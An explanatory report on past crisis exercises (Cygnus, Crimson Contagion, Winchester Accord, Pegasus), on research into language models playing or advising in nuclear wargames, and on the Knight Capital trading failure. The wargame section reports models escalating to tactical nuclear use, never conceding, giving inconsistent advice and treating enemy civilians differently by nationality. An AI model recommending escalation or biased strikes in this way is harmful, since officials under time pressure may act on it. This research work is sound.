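Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2020) found that the command structures were sound but that plans, policies and capability were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Some organisations came to the exercise without a plan, and others had written one in the preceding months but had not trained anyone to use it. The 2011 national strategy referred to organisations that no longer existed.

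The biggest decision in the exercise was to introduce population triage, in which hospitals ration treatment according to who is most likely to benefit. Officials had no plan for explaining this to the public. Meanwhile, health officials were putting out the message that "the UK is well prepared for Swan Flu".

The best guide to what happened next is the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, by its chair, Heather Hallett (2024), *Module 1*. It allows a comparison between Cygnus and the first months of the pandemic:

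| What Cygnus raised or left out | Work by early 2020 | First months of Covid-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseen: ministers would need emergency powers | Officials had drafted a flu bill | The draft became the basis of the Coronavirus Act 2020 |
| Foreseen: care homes would struggle to take patients from hospitals | Surge planning for social care was unfinished | Hospitals moved patients into care homes, many of them untested |
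| Foreseen: nobody had an overview of who does what | Officials had paused this work to plan for a no-deal Brexit | The country still had its 2011 strategy |
| Foreseen: staff would need protective equipment | The government had a stockpile and an updated delivery list for care homes | The stockpile never ran out nationally, according to the top health official, but some places ran short |
| Missed: how to contain a virus in its first weeks | None arising from Cygnus, which started in week seven | Officials built mass testing and contact tracing from scratch |

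The last row is probably the most important. The organisers started the exercise in week seven, when the virus had already spread, so players didn't have to consider how to stop it. Hallett found that no British exercise before Covid-19 had rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing, compulsory distancing or lockdowns. If the government had acted on every lesson from Cygnus, it would have managed the peak of a flu pandemic better but still lacked a system for containing a new coronavirus.

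### The questions Cygnus left out

Officials had discussed containment eight months before Cygnus, in a smaller exercise called Alice. In the scenario, an outbreak of MERS, a deadly coronavirus, grew from three patients to 50 confirmed cases with 650 possible contacts. Players asked how South Korea had handled its MERS outbreak in 2015, when it quarantined about 17,000 people. They debated whether to isolate people at home or in hotels, and whether isolation should be compulsory.

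The exercise produced 12 actions, including a test that laboratories could scale up, a briefing paper on South Korea and a comparison of quarantine with self-isolation. The Department of Health was supposed to assign each action but never did. When Covid-19 arrived, it had completed neither the paper on South Korea nor the quarantine plan. In September 2020 the department conceded that a fuller understanding of Asian countries' responses might have helped it start building testing systems earlier.

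Alice covered containment on a small scale, while Cygnus covered a vast outbreak without containment. Someone could have read both reports in an afternoon, but according to Hallett, nobody in the department or Public Health England put the two together and asked how Britain might slow or stop a new disease that could cause a pandemic.

At a meeting in February 2017, ministers agreed to consider keeping non-essential workers at home, planning for different kinds of pandemic, and taking more radical measures to slow transmission. But the officials who then wrote the work plan left out all three.

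### What counts as finished

When the UK government published the Cygnus report in October 2020, it said it had accepted all the recommendations. *About Exercise Cygnus* states that "actions on all 22 recommendations have been taken forward". But according to an internal review from that June, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) later released, officials had fully addressed eight of the 22 lessons, partly addressed six, and were still working on the other eight. Both accounts can be true, because an action that has been "taken forward" may still be unfinished.

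The count of 14 unfinished lessons slightly overstates the work left undone. Officials listed the lesson on antiviral drugs as ongoing partly because they continually review the plans for using those drugs, a task that can never be complete.

But officials counted some lessons as complete while work on them remained. They counted the work on hospital surges and triage as complete because the health service had written two internal briefing papers, but in November 2019 the service was still developing the guidance that hospitals would use. They also counted the lesson on staff absence as complete, although they had written a checklist for businesses and paused plans to send it.

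A hospital manager facing a surge needs instructions, beds and staff, which a briefing paper in London does not provide. The status check measured whether officials had acted on each lesson. Officials would have had to test the hospitals to find out whether they could now cope.

### Crimson Contagion

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran Crimson Contagion from 13 to 16 August 2019, in a series that also included two tabletop exercises and a seminar. The scenario was a flu pandemic that began in China and spread with international tourists. According to HuffPost, by the time authorities declared a pandemic, 47 days after the first outbreak, 110 million Americans were expected to become ill. Players came from 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 15 tribal nations and pueblos, 74 local health departments and regional coalitions, and 87 hospitals.

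HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) lists these problems among many others:

- HHS had to lead the response but had no mechanism for giving other departments tasks, and too little money to pay them.
- It would need more than $10 billion immediately for vaccines and other supplies.
- American factories could not make enough masks, syringes or vaccines, and other countries would be competing for imports.
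- States didn't know which channels to use when asking for help.
- HHS and FEMA used different information systems and sent separate briefings to the White House.

Nineteen years after TOPOFF, conference calls again caused problems. Players were confused about what the national calls were for and who should be on them, which made it harder for states and federal agencies to coordinate.

Several of these problems appeared within months. Hospitals ran short of masks in the spring of 2020, and states competed to buy them. HHS declared a public health emergency on 31 January, but Congress did not provide its first emergency package, worth $8.3 billion, until five weeks later. In March the White House put FEMA in charge of coordinating the federal response.

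The exercise was a poorer guide to other events. HHS thought the law would probably prevent FEMA from using its disaster fund in a pandemic, but the president made that money available by declaring an emergency on 13 March. None of the report's main findings concerned what to do if the government's own diagnostic test failed. The first test kits the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent out were faulty, which delayed testing by weeks.

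According to HuffPost, the New York Times reported that the Trump administration did little about many of the lessons. But the HHS official in charge signed the introduction to the after-action report on 9 December 2019, only about three weeks before Chinese authorities identified a cluster of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan. That was enough time for officials to agree who would speak on which call, but not to build a mask industry.

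HHS had much longer to act on earlier advice. Between 2007 and January 2022, GAO, Congress's auditor, made 115 recommendations about how HHS leads and coordinates responses to health emergencies. HHS had implemented 33 of them, according to the Press Herald. One of the first was for HHS and the Department of Homeland Security to hold rigorous joint exercises. The Sun Journal reports that GAO judged this recommendation not implemented even though Crimson Contagion had brought the two departments together, presumably because GAO wanted more than one exercise in 12 years.

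After the pandemic, GAO (2024) listed a plan for supply shortages and a comprehensive testing strategy among its recommendations to HHS. Crimson Contagion had clearly exposed the need for the plan, but the need for a testing strategy got much less attention.

### One inspector in Manchester

Winchester Accord tested a much shorter emergency. In May 2016, police and other services in Manchester responded to a mock terrorist attack at the Trafford Centre, a shopping mall. The force duty officer, the police inspector who takes initial command of a major incident, could not keep up with all the duties of the post. The emergency services also communicated poorly with each other.

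Later that year, police inspectors from outside the force reviewed its readiness for a terrorist attack. Ng (2021) reports in *Manchester Arena bombing inquiry* that the inspectors warned an assistant chief constable about "over-reliance" on the force duty officer. The force therefore had the same warning from two sources six months before the bombing.

On the night of 22 May 2017 a suicide bomber killed 22 people at Manchester Arena. By 10.57pm, 26 minutes after the explosion, the force duty officer, Inspector Dale Sexton, was struggling to manage his different roles and was hard to reach by phone, according to The Independent's account of the public inquiry. The police, fire and ambulance services had no shared meeting point and no radio channel linking their control rooms. Police Professional's *Inquiry criticises failures of emergency services on night of Manchester bombing* lists both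 among the 12 main failures the inquiry identified.

Sexton had also declared Operation Plato, the plan for a roaming terrorist attack, without telling the other services. He told the inquiry that he had done this deliberately because he feared they would refuse to send key responders into the foyer where the bomb had exploded. He also denied being overwhelmed, but the inquiry's chair, Sir John Saunders, concluded that Sexton "simply had too much to do".

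If Sexton's account is right, an assistant might have answered his phone without changing his decision to keep quiet about Operation Plato. Overload explains the unanswered calls better than it explains his silence. A shared radio channel might have helped with both problems, because the other services could have asked the police directly what was happening.

Saunders called Winchester Accord a "significant missed opportunity" to plan a better response, according to the Jersey Evening Post's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response ‘overburdened by number of tasks’*. In a statement on the inquiry's findings, Greater Manchester Police admitted that it had not acted on earlier exercises that could have reduced the burden on the inspector.

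The changes since then are modest, which makes the delay harder to excuse. Professional Security reports that the emergency services and their control rooms now have a radio channel for immediate contact at any hour. A liaison officer also sits with the force duty officer during working hours, and a dedicated emergency phone line covers all other times. The bomb went off at 10.31 on a Monday night, so the liaison officer would not have been there, and the phone line would have helped only if the duty officer had someone free to answer it.

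### Why nobody fixed the problems

Exercise Alice is the simplest case, because no one was responsible for its 12 actions. Cygnus is more puzzling, because in March 2017 the government set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to follow it up, chaired by officials from two departments, with a work plan and a deadline of early 2018.

The board lacked staff. In August 2017 the head of the government's emergency planning office warned the national security adviser about "a lack of resource committed to the programme". Operation Yellowhammer, the planning for a no-deal Brexit, then took staff away. The board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, and its next meeting was on 23 January 2020. In Northern Ireland, an official described the emergency planning branch in late 2019 as "not fit for purpose" after years without investment.

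The ministers Oliver Dowden and Michael Gove told Hallett that Yellowhammer also helped. It gave the government about 15,000 extra staff it could redeploy, larger medicine stocks and a better understanding of supply chains. They have a point, but Hallett thinks the board would have missed its deadline even without Brexit. In April 2018, ministers had already promised the next progress report for early 2019, a year after the work should have been complete, and no one faced consequences for the delay.

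The existence of a board on pandemic flu may have made matters worse. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, said he found it "reassuring" because there was a structure to deal with the problem. He might have asked more questions if he had heard that nobody was working on it.

Officials made more progress on work they could finish by writing than on work that required beds, laboratories or staff. They drafted a flu bill, which was useful, produced briefing papers and a planning standard, and set up an ethics committee. A planning team can draft a bill with the people it has, but a scalable testing system needs a minister to pay for laboratories that may stand idle for years.

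Britain held 13 major exercises between 2003 and 2018, according to Hallett's timeline, and the same subjects kept coming up, including testing, isolation, border controls and spare capacity in hospitals and care homes. As with GridEx, each exercise led new people to discover problems that earlier exercises had already found. Testing the same organisations again with the same demands would have shown which failures had been fixed.

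Secrecy also kept unfinished work from scrutiny. Only eight of 42 local resilience forums took part in Cygnus. The association representing local councils obtained the Cygnus report only after another body took legal action in 2020, and it did not learn about Alice until 2022. Its chief executive said that knowing about the quarantine issue would have changed local planning. Private care homes could not learn from Cygnus either, although the exercise had shown that hospitals would depend on them.

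The chief medical officer did, however, describe Cygnus's failings at a public event in Doha in November 2016, as Harry Lambert later reported in the New Statesman. This general admission did not help councils work out how many care workers they would need, and it evidently put little pressure on ministers.

Publication can also make reports less frank. In a review of US health emergencies, the National Academies found that worries about liability are among the barriers to frank after-action reports. An official who expects a finding to appear in a newspaper may also soften it. One compromise would be to keep individual names and security details private but publish each problem, the person responsible for fixing it, the money available and the date of the next test.

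### Exercise Pegasus

Hallett recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years. The government held Exercise Pegasus in autumn 2025 and called it the largest pandemic simulation in British history. The main exercise days were 18 September, 9 October and 30 October, according to a parliamentary answer on Parallel Parliament (2025). They covered the emergence of a disease, attempts to contain it, and efforts to limit harm. Every government department was due to take part, along with the devolved governments and local resilience forums.

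This design fills the main gap in Cygnus by making players deal with the weeks before the disease was widespread. Like Cygnus, Pegasus used a single disease, though ministers say in UK Parliament's *Pandemic Preparedness* (2025) that the lessons will apply to others. The health minister Ashley Dalton says in *Disease Control* (2025) that live play ended on 5 November 2025. The government planned a fourth phase, on recovery, for summer 2026.

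The public has seen little of what went wrong. The UK Government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, which replaced the 2011 strategy, draws on early findings and promises a full report in winter 2026. Hallett had recommended publishing a report within three months of an exercise and an action plan within six. The report would have been due in February 2026 if counted from the end of live play, or in November if counted from the end of the recovery phase, assuming that phase finished by the end of August.

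National Health Executive reports that the new strategy includes better services for mass testing and contact tracing, and larger stocks of laboratory materials. These measures respond to failures in 2020. But in 2024 Hallett had already urged the government to keep its testing and tracing systems ready, so readers can't tell which measures came from Pegasus and which the government would have adopted anyway. The full report could settle this by showing where players failed and which part of the strategy deals with each failure.

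Progress on the Inquiry's recommendations is easier to follow because the Cabinet Office keeps an online dashboard for them, described in its *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025). A similar public list for Pegasus would make it much easier to notice another year without a meeting.

### How prophetic were the warnings?

After a disaster, people can easily find an exercise report that seems to have predicted it. The summary of Crimson Contagion contains 33 headline findings, about two dozen of which describe problems. If a report lists 30 problems and a real emergency has a one in five chance of exposing each of them independently, the chance that at least one will appear is 99.9 percent, and six will appear on average. Six accurate warnings would look impressive in a newspaper article, even if the other 24 were irrelevant and the report had missed the worst failure.

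The choice of exercises adds to this effect. Cygnus and Winchester Accord became famous because a pandemic and a bombing followed. When an agency rehearses a disaster that never happens, no judge-led inquiry compares the exercise report with real events.

A fair comparison should also account for what officials already knew. The health service had run at full capacity every winter for more than a decade, so officials didn't need Cygnus to learn that hospitals would struggle in a pandemic. Cygnus was more informative about how hospitals would shift the strain to care homes. The plan to empty hospital beds assumed that care homes could take the patients, but local responders doubted it.

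The Winchester Accord exercise found that the officer in one particular police post would have too much to do early in an attack. A year later, during a real attack, the officer in the same post in the same force was overloaded within half an hour. This is by far the strongest of the comparisons, because the finding was specific and outside inspectors had independently identified the same weakness. A vague finding, such as a call for better coordination, would deserve little credit because almost any emergency would appear to confirm it.

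Even an accurate warning doesn't show how much acting on it would have helped. Hallett concludes that Britain would have been "far better prepared" if officials had carried out the lessons of past exercises. South Korea's experience gives that view some support. After its MERS outbreak, it built up isolation beds and a laboratory network that could expand quickly, and it responded rapidly to the first Covid-19 cases. But South Korea learned from a real outbreak, so its experience is stronger evidence that laboratories and isolation beds help than that an exercise can persuade a government to pay for them.

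Before another pandemic, the organisers of Pegasus could publish a ranked list of the five failures they consider most likely, along with the parts of the response they expect to work. This would make the next comparison fairer, because anyone could count the wrong predictions as well as the correct ones.

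## Crisis simulations in which AI systems advise or play

The duty officer in Manchester had too much to do within half an hour, and officials in the Denver plague exercise lost time in crowded conference calls. An AI system that reads every incoming report and drafts options within a minute would appeal to people in either position, especially when they had the least time to check its work. If checking a recommendation takes two hours, officials with only 90 minutes have to trust it or ignore it.

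*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. That promise does not cover the assessments and lists of options that reach those humans, so it matters what AI systems tend to recommend in a crisis and whether people in a hurry notice a bad recommendation. Most recent research is about the recommendations, and much of it comes from games in which language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play the leaders.

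### Three models with nuclear weapons

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once. The two invented countries resemble the superpowers of the early Cold War. One has better technology and 1,944 warheads, while the other has a much larger army and 347 warheads.

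In each turn, a model assesses the situation, forecasts the opponent's next move, announces an intention and then chooses an action, which need not match the announcement. Both sides move at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that range from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. Payne ranks the actions on a scale from -95 to 1,000, but the models see only descriptions of them. Nuclear-level actions carry a 5 to 15 percent risk of an accident that pushes the action further up the scale, and only the side that had the accident is told about it.

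By Payne's count, models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets, in 20 of the 21 games. The exception was a 40-turn game in which GPT-5.2 played itself. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when losing badly. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and attacks.

The count of 20 may be slightly too high. It seems to include any action ranked at 450 or above, the level of a single tactical strike, but two of the actions above that level are only threats. Payne mentions three occasions when a state threatened all-out nuclear attack although the game had not crossed the nuclear threshold. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents escalated its less extreme choices.

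### What the deadlines changed

Nine games had no deadline except a 40-turn limit, and the other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline and won six of eight with one. The median score of its most extreme action in each game rose from 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) without a deadline to 900 (between a threat against cities and a final warning) with one.

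GPT-5.2 had easier opponents in the deadline games, because five of the eight were against Gemini, the weakest player overall. But against Claude, it lost all three games without a deadline and won all three with one. If deadlines made no difference, the chance that its three wins against Claude would all fall in the deadline games is about 1 in 20.

A bigger difficulty is that Payne did not play the same scenario with and without a deadline. The briefings differed too:

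| Scenario | Deadline | What the briefing stressed | GPT-5.2's peak actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alliance test | None | Allies will defect if you look weak | 125–250 |
| Power transition | None | A rising power is challenging a declining one | 175–450 |
| Resource race | 15 turns | The winner takes all the mineral deposits | 450–725 |
| Standoff | 12 turns | Losing the territory would weaken your alliances | 850–950 |
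| Regime survival | 20 turns | Defeat means the end of your country's independence | 725–1,000 |
| First strike | 15 turns | Whoever hesitates faces annihilation | 950–1,000 |

The last two briefings come close to recommending a nuclear attack, so they are poor tests of a deadline's effect. The resource race is a fairer test because its briefing covers mining permits and doesn't mention nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2 still went at least as far as a tactical strike in both of its resource games. This is some evidence that the deadline itself matters, but two games is a very small sample.

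These deadlines also differ from the ones officials face, because Payne counted them in turns and a model went through the same steps on the last turn as on the first. In a real six-hour crisis, people have less time to think and also know that their last chance is approaching, but Payne's games test only the effect of a last chance.

As in Intelligence Rising, the rules also gave players an extra reason to gamble at the end of the game. In each turn, the side that escalates further gains territory, and the side with more territory at the deadline wins. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 when GPT-5.2 threatened Claude's cities and won outright. A real government would not automatically gain ground by making such a threat.

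Payne advises anyone testing a model for use in crises to test it with and without a deadline. This is good advice whatever the cause, because GPT-5.2 would have looked very restrained to someone who had seen only the games without a deadline.

### Human experts in the same game

No humans played Payne's games, so the games can't show whether people would have done better under the same rules. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, with the older models GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o in the same US-China wargame. In the game, an American carrier group faces Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait, and each team recommends rules for using a new AI weapon. In the second move, the weapon misfires and causes Chinese casualties, and the team plans what to do next.

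The researchers ran 80 simulated games for each version of the set-up. In the main comparison, a model wrote out a discussion among the members of a team and then chose from 21 possible actions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 about as often as the teams of human experts did, while the newer models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, matched them on only 10 and 9. GPT-3.5 was also more likely than the other two to fire at Chinese vessels, so a close match with the experts did not guarantee caution. The model fired more often when the briefing included the president's priorities, even though one of them was to avoid escalating the crisis.

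In the simulated discussions, the characters made short statements and rarely disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony". Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference to the team's choices. This is a serious weakness in a substitute for a crisis team, which includes several people partly so that one of them may raise an awkward problem.

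Lamparth and colleagues expected more capable models to hold better discussions, and current models may well do so. The study's lasting value is its method of comparing models with human teams. Without that comparison, a reader could not tell whether a model's aggression came from the model or was a normal response to the scenario.

### Asking newer models for advice

Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and the company Scale AI, tested eight models with single questions instead of whole games. Each of the 76 escalation scenarios offered five options, from no escalation to nuclear use. Every model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2 percent of its answers, but a nuclear threat in 8 to 22 percent.

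GPT-5.2 was one of the eight, yet 95 percent of games in Payne's tournament included nuclear use. Part of the difference arises because Payne's figure counts games instead of individual choices. An average game in the tournament lasts about 16 turns and has two players, which gives about 32 chances to use a nuclear weapon. If each player used one on 2 percent of turns, independently, nearly half of all games would include nuclear use. The rules, the scenarios or an opponent that is also escalating could explain the rest.

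The models often changed their answers, which is more worrying for an official in a hurry. Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times, with the options in random order. All five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation questions. For 24 percent, the same model chose a nuclear option at least once and a non-nuclear option at least once. An official who asked only once would see a confident recommendation and not know that asking again might produce a different one.

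Asking a model the same question five times takes very little extra time and would be a sensible precaution, but it would not show which answer is right. Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

The advice also depends on details that an official might not expect to matter:

- **The country receiving the advice.** On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that some of this may reflect real differences in nuclear policy.
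- **The language.** *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a test in which nine models advised the only nuclear-armed player in a board game, and only the language varied. Some models recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English, according to Jensen and colleagues.
- **The victims.** Fitoussi (2026), in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, asked models whether to save 1,000 of their own civilians with a strike that would kill 1,000 of the enemy's. Claude Sonnet 5.5 never struck in 32 attempts when the enemy civilians were American, and struck 27 times when they were Iranian.

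Fitoussi's test is informal and uses one basic dilemma, but it is the only one of these to include models from late 2026. The gap between 0 and 27 is far too large to be chance. The pattern did not appear in Claude Opus 5.5, from the same company, so a government can't assume a test of one model applies to closely related models.

### Where does the escalation come from?

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a simulated border crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. Dustin League and William Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, expected their AI players to start a nuclear war. The players avoided war in the first version, where they set their own goals, and again in the second, where the researchers gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons. In the third version, Red had an explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms,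 and the players used nuclear weapons.

League and Dawson suspect that escalation comes from the goals a game sets, not from the models. They also let their players write moves in their own words, while Payne's players chose from a list. They acknowledge that they ran each version too few times to tell which difference mattered.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, blame AI models' tendency to escalate on the texts they learn from. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. There is much less writing on how to accept a defeat or end a nuclear war after the first few strikes. A model trained on these texts would have many more examples of escalating than of backing down.

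The evidence so far suggests that how far a crisis escalates depends on both the model and the scenario. In Payne's alliance scenario, GPT-5.2 playing itself never went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, while a game between Claude and Gemini escalated to a threat against cities. The rules and briefing were the same, so the difference must come from the models or from luck. But GPT-5.2 behaved very differently from one scenario to another, which a fixed disposition would not explain.

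League and Dawson propose an experiment that would separate some of these causes. It would use one scenario and one fixed version of a model, and vary whether players choose from a list or write their own moves, and whether they receive a goal or set their own, making four versions of the game. With 400 games split evenly, each comparison would be between two sets of 200 games, and a difference of more than about ten percentage points would be unlikely to arise by chance. Adding a deadline to half of the games would answer the question that Payne's design left open.

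The organisers would have to keep the same referee throughout. When players write their own moves, the referee decides the results, and a language model in that role could make a crisis worse even if no player chose to. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, lists this among five ways wargames with language models can fail. He argues that no such game should inform policy without a safety case, a documented and auditable argument that the game is fit for that use.

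Testing the explanation about training texts would take a different experiment. Researchers could train one copy of an open-weight model on extra writing about ending wars and another on the same amount of unrelated text, then have both play the same game. They should also give the game to teams of human experts. If the experts, like the models, used nuclear weapons in nearly every game, the game's rules would be the likely cause.

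Even a well-behaved AI player may be repeating history instead of reasoning about the situation. League and Dawson ran a set of Napoleonic wargames in which France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever was happening in the game. A model that repeats history will be least useful in a crisis without a precedent, and most of the AI emergencies in these exercises are unprecedented.

### An AI that played Russia

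In November 2025, George Mason University's National Security Institute ran a game in which 15 defence attachés and senior officers from 12 NATO countries faced ChatGPT 4.0 in the role of Russia (Wolfe, 2026, *Playing the Adversary*). The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform, with a naval escort, anchored in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. The AI's instructions assigned weights to Russian institutions and priorities, and called for caution, including a penalty for actions that risked retaliation.

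The AI kept up the pressure without starting open conflict or making a nuclear threat. When Norway tried to inspect the platform, the AI sent armed coast guard ships, protested at the UN, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and staged media footage. These moves split the attachés between those who wanted to keep pushing and those who feared losing the public argument.

This fits the idea that instructions and rules shape how far a model escalates, though the model, the scenario and the human opponents also differed from Payne's. Russia specialists who reviewed the game found the AI too logical and said that real Russian leaders take more risks and make more dramatic gestures. A team that practised only against this AI might be unprepared for a sudden nuclear threat.

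Some participants said the speed of the AI's replies put them under constant pressure. The NATO side had 30 minutes per turn to reach majority agreement and did nothing that turn if it failed, while the AI had no colleagues to persuade. Wolfe's report gives about 24 hours of scenario time for the whole game in one place and 24 hours for each turn in another, so a 30-minute turn represented either about five hours or a full day. Organisers who want to study human delay could hold back the AI's replies for as long as a real government would take, or test several delays.

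The AI also got facts wrong. It justified a "Scientific Safety Zone" around the platform by citing a 1974 convention on safety at sea, but the Latvian attaché pointed out that the convention doesn't provide for such zones. A false legal claim can be realistic when it comes from an opponent, and this one led to a useful debate about how to answer it. But if an AI adviser made the same mistake and nobody in the room knew the convention, a government could take a worthless argument to the UN.

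### People with AI assistants

The CIA and In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, have tried giving players AI assistants. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes an April 2025 game in which six people, each with an assistant, worked out a response to a geopolitical crisis. Players chose their assistant from six personalities, including a Pacifist, an Aggressor, a Tactician and a Strategist.

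The players used their assistants often, mainly to understand the scenario, look up facts, compare options and draft recommendations. Three-quarters of those surveyed said the assistant had helped them or their team achieve their goals, and the same share said it had suggested something they had not considered. Some of the six players evidently did not answer, since three-quarters of six is not a whole number. There was no comparison group without assistants, and nobody judged whether the resulting decisions were good.

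Everyone who answered the survey agreed that the assistant "seemed accurate", but only one player, who had much more experience writing prompts than the others, had asked it for its sources and reasoning. This is worrying because an assistant can seem accurate when it is wrong. Brennan and colleagues count a model's tendency to invent plausible details as an advantage in a wargame, where it has to fill in a fictional world, but the same tendency would be a serious fault during a real emergency.

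Long AI answers discouraged players. Some ran to more than 1,000 words and would take about four minutes to read, which is longer than each player would have to speak in a turn of a typical two-hour tabletop exercise. Brennan and colleagues suggest giving players sample prompts that produce shorter replies. Shorter replies leave more time to check the advice, but they may omit the caveats that would prompt players to check it.

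Letting people choose an assistant's personality has a similar drawback. A player who asked the Aggressor for military options got a detailed list. If a defence minister picks the Aggressor and a foreign minister picks the Pacifist, each may arrive at the meeting with a better case for the view they already held. A chair with little time could give both ministers both assistants, or have one assistant argue against each proposal.

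### Do people notice when the machine is wrong?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. If an AI adviser is wrong one time in ten, an unhurried official who catches four out of five errors would base 2 percent of decisions on bad advice. A hurried official who catches only one in five would base 8 percent of decisions on bad advice from the same adviser.

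*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment in this area, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants did an identification task with help from either a human or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among people who knew the most. If officials respond as the public did, a one-hour introduction to AI could make them worse at using it.

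Longer training may help. Michael Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that research with American military cadets suggests training could reduce automation bias, but that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the military today. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, also recommend better design and procedures, drawing on accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot, airliners, and army and navy air defences. These accidents show that automation bias occurs when lives are at stake, but not how often people correctly overrule a machine, because that seldom leads to an investigation.

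One experiment comes closer to a crisis with only minutes to decide. *AI-nuclear integration*, a summary of an undergraduate thesis, describes a survey that puts participants in a position like that of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a warning of an American missile attack was false. An AI system indicates that an attack is likely, and participants must decide how far to trust it. The thesis reports evidence of automation bias, which supports the worry that giving a human the final say is not enough of a safeguard. However, people answering a survey at home may behave very differently from officers on duty.

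None of these studies varies how much time people have to decide. Horowitz and Kahn report effects from the difficulty of the task, trust in AI, and how competent the adviser was said to be, but not from a shorter deadline. It is therefore plausible but untested that people rely on AI more as time runs out. People in a hurry might also ignore an unfamiliar system and fall back on what they know.

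An organiser could test how deadlines affect teams' use of AI advice by giving teams the same crisis with either 15 minutes or two hours to decide, and giving some teams in each group an AI adviser that makes one serious mistake. The adviser should give good advice on other points, because a team that rejects everything would avoid the mistake but lose the benefit of the adviser. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis wargames run as an experiment with players who had at least ten years of national security experience, so recruiting suitable people is possible. For each deadline, the organiser could measure how often teams followed the good advice and how often they followed the bad.

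## Real incidents with deadlines of minutes to days

The organisers of these simulations set the deadlines. On 1 August 2012, staff at the American stockbroker Knight Capital faced a real one, because the firm's software was buying and selling shares that nobody had ordered. They took about 45 minutes to stop it, and the firm lost more than $460 million, an average of about $10 million a minute.

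### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, set out what happened in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

The New York Stock Exchange was starting a new programme for small investors' orders that morning. To take part, Knight had written new code for its order router, the software that splits a customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and it reused the setting that had switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, where the setting still switched on Power Peg. In 2005 Knight had also moved the counter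 that stopped Power Peg when an order was complete, so the old code kept sending orders.

| Time | What staff could have known | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| From 27 July | One server lacked the new code | Nobody checked the technician's work, and no procedure required it |
| 8.01–9.30am, 1 August | Knight's system sent staff 97 emails about the error "Power Peg disabled" | Nobody acted on them |
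| 9.30am | A large position was building up in one account | Senior staff noticed, but the router kept trading |
| 9.30–10.15am | The source of the trades was hard to identify | Technology staff tried to repair the system while it was running |
| About 10.15am | Knight held $6.65 billion in unwanted positions | Staff stopped the orders |

The emails gave Knight almost an hour and a half to find the fault before the market opened. The SEC argues that a procedure for monitoring them could have prevented the incident. That is plausible, but an investigator who already knows the cause can pick out the important email much more easily than an employee with a full inbox. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. An employee who did read them might not have recognised the name of a function out of use for nine years.

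The problem was obvious once the market opened, but staff misdiagnosed it and removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Undoing the latest change is a normal first response to a software fault, because that change is often the cause, and the new code had gone into use that morning. But without the new code, the reused setting switched on Power Peg on those seven servers too. If new orders were spread evenly across the servers, the share going wrong rose from one in eight to all of them. The SEC doesn't say how much of the loss came after this attempted repair.

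Disconnecting the router would have been a no-regret action because it would have stopped the losses whatever the cause. The router handled at least 1 percent of all trading in listed American shares, but losing a morning's business would have cost much less than losing $10 million a minute. Staff had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Without it, an engineer who thinks the repair is five minutes away has a reason to keep trying, and may put off disconnecting the system again and again.

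An automatic limit would have stopped the router faster than any person could. The account where the positions were building up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop trading. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in about a second. A limit that low might have interrupted normal business, but even a $200 million limit would have stopped the router in under a minute and a half. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, but for the firm's overall risk it relied on people watching a screen that showed no limits, had no alarm, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

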